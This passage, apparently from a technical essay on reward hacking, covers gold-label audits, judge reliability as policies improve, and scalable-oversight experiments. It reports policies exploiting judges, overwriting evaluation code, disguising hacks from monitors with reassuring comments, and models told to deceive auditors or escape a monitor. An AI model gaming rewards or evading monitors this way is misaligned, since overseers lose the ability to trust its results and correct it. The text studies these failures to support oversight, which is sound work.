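If 10% of prompts get worse and 5% get better, V is 0.1475 and about 460 prompts are enough. If 20% get worse and 15% get better, the audit needs about 1,090 prompts. The saving depends on how consistently the policy answers each prompt. The audit prompts should stay out of training so that the policy cannot memorise their answers.

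Labelling several answers to the same prompt adds less information than labelling answers to different prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt. If soundness were correlated as strongly, eight answers would carry as much information about overall quality as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent answers. An audit without reused prompts would then need about 7,200 answers to 900 prompts, while one answer to each of 1,530 prompts would give the same information with far fewer labels.

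A developer mainly worried about false positives can label only the answers that the judge accepts. By the formula, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of accepted answers that are unsound requires about 200 labels per checkpoint. This audit cannot detect a judge that has started to reject good work, which was a danger in the case where a critic exploited its judge.

Repeated audits also produce false alarms. When quality has not changed, a two-sided test at the 5% level still shows a fall 2.5% of the time. Over 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm about a fall is about 40% if the tests are independent. Confirming each alarm on a fresh sample reduces that chance to about 1%, but lowers the chance of detecting a real fall at any one checkpoint from 80% to 64%.

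Audits must also be frequent. In one CHERRL run, the share of answers with the planted wording rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. Audits 50 steps apart could miss the whole rise. Measuring exposure before training can suggest which patterns to look for, and a simulation may help decide when to look. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used a few smaller training runs to predict when hacking would begin in new coding runs. Their median predictions had a relative error of 11.3%, so for an onset at step 300, a typical prediction might be about 34 steps off. Onsets varied substantially even between repeated runs, so a single predicted step is not enough to plan audits around.

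Testing the policy itself may give early warning of reward hacking with less effort than a full audit. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested how well a policy could assess whether an answer was right, predict whether it would be rewarded, and reason about gaps between the two. This ability predicted later hacking while the visible rate was still low. Developers could use it to decide when to run a full audit, but it doesn't measure the quality of the policy's answers.

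### The judged part needs its own audit

In a hybrid reward, the checker provides gold labels for the part it tests, so tracking arithmetic accuracy in the discount task requires no extra labeling. The interpretation needs separate gold labels, and combining the two parts can hide a decline in interpretation accuracy.

| Measure | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass the checker | 80% | 95% |
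| Interpretations the judge accepts | 60% | 70% |
| Interpretations that are sound | 60% | 55% |
| Average reward, half from each part | 0.700 | 0.825 |
| Average gold score, half from each part | 0.700 | 0.750 |

Separate scores for interpretation and arithmetic show that the judge is accepting more interpretations while fewer are sound. The combined gold score still rises because the arithmetic has improved. The reward rises too, so without the separate scores the run would look healthy apart from a modest gap between the reward and the gold score.

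The sample should include many answers that pass the checker, because late in a run every answer in a group often passes and only the judge's score distinguishes them. The developer should still report results for all answers, because the set of answers that pass changes as the policy improves.

### Responding to an alarm

Stopping the run prevents further damage and gives the developer time to confirm the alarm. If the policy is already good enough, the developer can end training and keep the checkpoint with the best gold score. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best and the final checkpoint, which shows how much quality a run lost after its peak.

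To continue training, the developer has to choose a checkpoint from before the hacking began. The checkpoint from the last audit without an alarm may be too late, because even an audit with an 80% chance of detecting a fall can miss it. An estimated onset can also be late. In the fixed-format run, the agent estimated that the hacking began at step 383, but by then the policy had already been exploiting its judge for about 80 steps. Going back further loses some real improvement but removes more of the learned exploit.

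If the policy is rolled back but the judge stays the same, the policy will probably find the same flaw again. Replacing the judge without rolling back can leave the exploit in the policy. Egashira and colleagues' policy kept producing its trigger even when a perfect checker periodically replaced the flawed one. Beigi and colleagues found that a policy could still predict its reward after gold rewards suppressed visible hacking, and that when the evaluator changed, the policy shifted to whichever flaw still earned reward. The safest response is to do both, after confirming on stored answers that the new judge rejects the old exploit without rejecting good work.

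### Training on the alarm

Subtracting points whenever a monitor flags an answer can train the policy to disguise its exploits. Suppose an exploit adds 0.4 points to the reward and the penalty is 1 point. If the monitor catches the exploit 90% of the time, using it lowers the reward by 0.5 points on average. If the monitor catches a disguised version only 20% of the time, using that version raises the reward by 0.2 points on average, so training favours it.

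*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that language-model monitors more often missed hacks in code with reassuring comments or print statements, including one announcing that all tests had passed, though the correlation for that statement was tiny (−0.035). More accurate idealised monitors led to better policies after training, but realistic monitors did worse than this trend predicted. A likely reason is that policies can learn to trigger a real monitor's mistakes, as they do with a judge's.

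Once the monitor is part of the reward, a low rate of flagged answers no longer means that hacking is rare. A monitor that catches 90% of exploits flags about 2% of answers when 2.2% of them contain one. It also flags 2% when every answer contains a different exploit that it catches only 2% of the time. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports training runs with low flag rates that differed only in their random seeds. Some contained little hacking, while in others nearly every answer was a hack.

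*hacktrace* (2026) mentions filtering flagged answers out of the update, which avoids an explicit penalty. But an exploit that the monitor misses still receives a positive advantage, so disguised versions can spread under a filter too.

Training on a signal that detects hacking can still reduce hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy learned to overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The researchers found a pattern in the policy's activations associated with shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of answers that showed it strongly. The hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Because some hacking remained, developers of such a system would need a second measure, kept out of training, to know how often it occurred.

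Restarting runs until one raises no alarm also selects for hacking that the alarm misses, though much more weakly than training on the alarm does. Suppose half of all runs involve hacking, and the alarm detects 80% of those with no false alarms. Among the runs that raise no alarm, one in six still involves hacking, compared with one in two among all runs. The developer should therefore audit the chosen run with gold labels that were not used to choose it.

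## What happens to judging as the policy reaches the judge's ability

A judge can become less reliable even if the policy never learns to exploit it, because a better policy may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Whether this happens by the time the policy matches the judge's ability depends partly on how ability is defined.

### Size, solving and spotting errors

Developers can compare a policy and its judge by number of parameters, share of problems solved, or how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These measures can give different results for the same two models. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as both solvers and judges. On hard problems, which only 20% to 30% of attempts solved, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, although the latter has more than twice as many parameters. The two were about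 equally good as judges, with a balanced accuracy of around 0.7.

A model that can solve a problem may still judge other answers to it poorly. On the easiest problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1.

Training depends most directly on how well the judge can tell the policy's own right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's size and solving ability matter only as far as they affect this. In Wang's crossed pairs, the judge's quality also seemed to matter more than its lead over the policy.

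### The case for decline

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. A judge tends to miss mistakes that it would make itself.
2. As a policy improves, its obvious mistakes disappear first, and the ones that remain are subtler.
3. The judge therefore accepts a growing share of the policy's wrong answers.

The claim about shared mistakes has a plausible mechanism. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. If the judge and the policy overlook the same case, their answers match and the judge accepts the policy's answer. However, the direct evidence is mostly about correct answers that judges reject. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

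*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models shared mistakes by giving each wrong answer its own probability of acceptance. A judge can have a low average acceptance rate on a random sample of mistakes and still accept the policy's most common ones almost every time.

The evidence that mistakes become subtler is stronger. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. Wrong answers from stronger models had fewer of these surface errors. A stronger model might instead overlook a case early on and reason consistently from there, which leaves little for a judge to notice.

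*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern on frontier mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged solutions step by step. All three identified mistakes more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps as correct and could not identify the stronger models' mistakes.

### From 0.68 to 0.17

Qwen2.5-72B showed the largest reported decline as a judge. Zhou and colleagues found that it rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, so it was at most 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for Qwen3-32B.

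Each of the 15 models attempted 2,347 mathematics problems 64 times. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Stronger models tend to fail on harder problems, which could have distorted the comparison, so the team kept only problems that every model had got wrong at least once and compared one wrong answer per problem from each model. Nearly all the judges rejected fewer of these wrong answers as the models got stronger. Rejection rates also fell on tests of general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

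Errors in the answer key could explain part of the fall. If the key is wrong, a strong model's right answer counts as wrong, and a judge that accepts it appears to have made a mistake. Weaker models are less likely to find the right answer in such cases, so this happens less often with their answers.

The comparison used different models rather than early and late checkpoints of one policy, and Gupta and Joshi caution that it comes from outside reinforcement learning. Wang's judges accepted more wrong answers as training went on, but the policies barely became more accurate on new problems, so greater ability cannot explain that rise. In a long training run, the policy could both become more capable and learn to exploit the judge, and the two effects could add up.

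Judges that reasoned at length followed the same pattern, but their rejection rates fell less. A stronger judge helped little with answers from strong models. Keeping only the answers that GPT-4o accepted raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, and a 7-billion-parameter judge gave a similar gain.

### A judge that still looks reliable

This kind of decline is easy to miss. Suppose 60% of the policy's interpretations in the discount task are sound early in the run and 90% later. The judge accepts 90% of the sound ones throughout, but its false-positive rate rises from 20% to 80%. The table shows the judge's verdicts on 100 interpretations at each stage.

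| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Sound interpretations accepted | 54 of 60 | 81 of 90 |
| Unsound interpretations accepted | 8 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of accepted interpretations that are unsound | 13% | 9% |
| Verdicts that match the gold label | 86% | 83% |
| J | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A developer who reads a sample of accepted interpretations would find fewer unsound ones than before. The judge's overall accuracy has fallen by only three points, because few unsound interpretations remain for it to misjudge.

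However, the training signal has become much weaker. In a large group, the expected gap in advantage between sound and unsound interpretations (J / s) falls from 1.44 to 0.32. Soundness explains about half of the variation in the judge's verdicts early on, but less than 1% later. The rest comes from chance or from other features of the answer, such as a confident tone. Training can reinforce those features, and the judge's remaining preference for sound work does little to counteract this.

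The example also assumes, optimistically, that the judge keeps accepting 90% of sound work. Gupta and Joshi report from Zhou and colleagues' data that a judge rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. If a judge accepts only 51% of right answers, J becomes negative once it accepts more than 51% of wrong ones, and training would then push the policy away from right answers. Giving the policy harder problems as it improves may make this happen sooner.

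### How many gold labels the judge can save

Detecting such a decline requires gold labels. Using the judge's verdicts alongside them can reduce the number needed, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the reduction is at most half when the judge is no better than the policy.

They consider a developer who has gold labels for a few answers and the judge's verdicts on many more. The labelled answers reveal how far the judge's average is from the truth, so the developer can correct the average of all the verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the gold labels, each gold label becomes worth at most this many labels:

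1 / (1 − ρ²)

For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ is the Matthews correlation coefficient. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the policy. The judge's verdicts, however many there are, can then at most double the effective number of gold labels.

In the example, ρ² falls from about 0.50 to 0.009. An audit that would need 1,000 gold labels without the judge needs at least 500 with it early in the run, and about 990 later. The general limit on the saving applies only later in the run, when the judge is right 83% of the time and the policy 90%, but the actual saving is then far below it.

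On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, yes-or-no verdicts never saved more than half of the labels unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the policy can save more. If it makes half as many, each gold label can provide up to four labels' worth of information instead of two.

Dorner and colleagues also show how a weaker judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and developers grade models against its answers. A policy that gets the same 80 right agrees with the judge on all 100. A better policy that corrects 10 of the judge's mistakes agrees on only 90, so it scores lower. Rewarding agreement with the judge would train the policy to reproduce the judge's mistakes.

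The theorem concerns estimates of average quality from randomly sampled answers and assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could save more labels where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

### When checking is easier than solving

The prime factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them. A judge can remain useful for such a task however capable the policy becomes. Part of the discount task is also easy to check, since a judge can look up the growth rates that a critic cites.

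Judges often lose this advantage by trying to solve the whole problem. If a judge accepts only answers that match its own, and each problem has one right answer, then

J = a − c

where a is the share of the policy's right answers on which the judge is also right, and c is the share of the policy's wrong answers on which the judge makes the same mistake. With a at 0.7 and c at 0, J is 0.7 even if the policy solves 95% of problems. If c is 0.6, J is only 0.1.

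A judge can keep working after the policy overtakes it at solving problems, because the formula does not include the policy's overall accuracy. The danger is that the policy's remaining mistakes increasingly match the judge's. In the DeepMind team's runs, the policy passed its frozen judge's accuracy and kept improving before it declined.

A judge that solves problems badly can still do harm when there are few possible answers. On a question with three options, a judge that always chooses a wrong one rejects every right answer. If it chooses between the two wrong options at random, it accepts half of the wrong answers, so J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why some judges did worse than chance on the hardest verbal reasoning questions.

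### References, tools and more computation

A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself, but it still does worse on hard items. Gupta and Joshi report that general-purpose models lost about 20 points on these items, while the best judging systems lost about 8.

Tools can make part of the verdict independent of the judge's ability. In one system that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model translates the policy's most common answer into Lean, a formal language for proofs, and a proof checker confirms it. Training with this reward matched training with true answers for three models. One of them averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with true answers. But the checker confirms only the formal statement, which may differ in meaning from the original problem. Only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right.

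Even unreliable tools can help if developers limit their influence. In another experiment in the survey, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were right. Using its verdicts to weight a vote improved on ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer it rejected made training worse.

More computation helps less when it only repeats the same judgement, for the same reason that similar judges add little to an ensemble. If a judge always accepts the same fifth of wrong answers and always rejects the rest, 20% of wrong answers will still pass however many times it checks them.

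A second model may also add little if it knows the same things as the first. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives the gain from a debate between two models as

gain = √(K² + η²) − K

where K is the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and η measures the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. With K at 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds only 0.006, while an η of 0.6 adds 0.2. If the models have the same knowledge, η is zero and debate adds nothing.

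The theory assumes that each model gives the best answer it is capable of. A policy trained on a flawed reward may give worse answers than it could, so Young's result does not contradict the DeepMind team's gain from a critic with the same weights as the policy.

### Oversight across a wider gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a weaker model can oversee a much stronger one. They used four games:

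- **Debate:** a judge reads two models' arguments and decides which side is correct, without access to the source material.
- **Mafia:** villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
- **Backdoor Code:** an auditor looks for malicious behaviour in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

They gave each model separate Elo ratings as an overseer (G) and as the overseen model (H), so that

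P(overseer succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

They then fitted these ratings against general ability, which they measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers. A 400-point gap there means the stronger model should win about 91% of comparisons.

At this gap, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who guesses in Debate succeeds half the time, so the weak judge added almost nothing there.

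The trend in Debate was more encouraging. In the main test, judges with more general ability did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant as their ability grew. The judge's quality may therefore matter more than the gap in ability between judge and debaters. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the overseen model gained more from general ability than the auditor did. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but did not hide them better.

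None of the models had been trained to beat these overseers. Engels and colleagues instructed them to deceive or escape, so the results show how a difference in ability affects oversight, but not the effect of the thousands of attempts a policy gets during a long run.

### Judging by the previous generation

Developers could avoid a wide gap in ability between judge and policy by dividing it into smaller steps. A trusted model judges a slightly stronger one during training, and the stronger model then judges the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, because each judge has to be trustworthy before it can train the next.

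Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first judge in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose also that checking is easier than deceiving, so the overseer has a 500-point advantage over a model of equal ability. With n equal steps, H − G is 800/n − 500 at each step.

| Steps | General gap per step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
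|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 400 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 200 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 100 | 91% | 47% |

Four steps give the best result here. Adding more steps makes each one safer but creates more chances to fail. The plan also depends heavily on the overseer's advantage. Without it, a single step succeeds 1% of the time and four steps 0.3%, because each judge is more likely to fail than to succeed. The game estimates at a 400-point gap already assume the best number of steps.

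The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a mistake can pass from one generation to the next. If a model has learned to claim that results "hold under alternative specifications" without checking, it may accept the same claim when it judges its successor.

The proposal also assumes that a judge remains reliable on answers from a newer model. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training judges to choose the right answer from a pair. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of mathematics problems. When the judges assessed answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%, their accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of judge and training method.

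Training new judges on the newer models' answers raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Continuing to train the old judges on those answers achieved almost the same result for two of three models and about half the gain for the third. Unfamiliar questions often reduced accuracy more than newer answers did, lowering it by as much as 10.2 points.

These losses look manageable, but no policy had trained against the judges, and the labels for retraining came from known answers. On tasks without known answers, developers would need new gold labels for each generation, often for problems that the previous generation could not reliably solve. Dorner and colleagues' result limits how much the old judge could reduce the number of new labels needed.

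A policy can also surpass its judge within a single run, as the DeepMind team's did. Keeping the two close in ability would then require replacing the judge partway through training with an earlier checkpoint of the policy, but that checkpoint would probably share many of the policy's mistakes.
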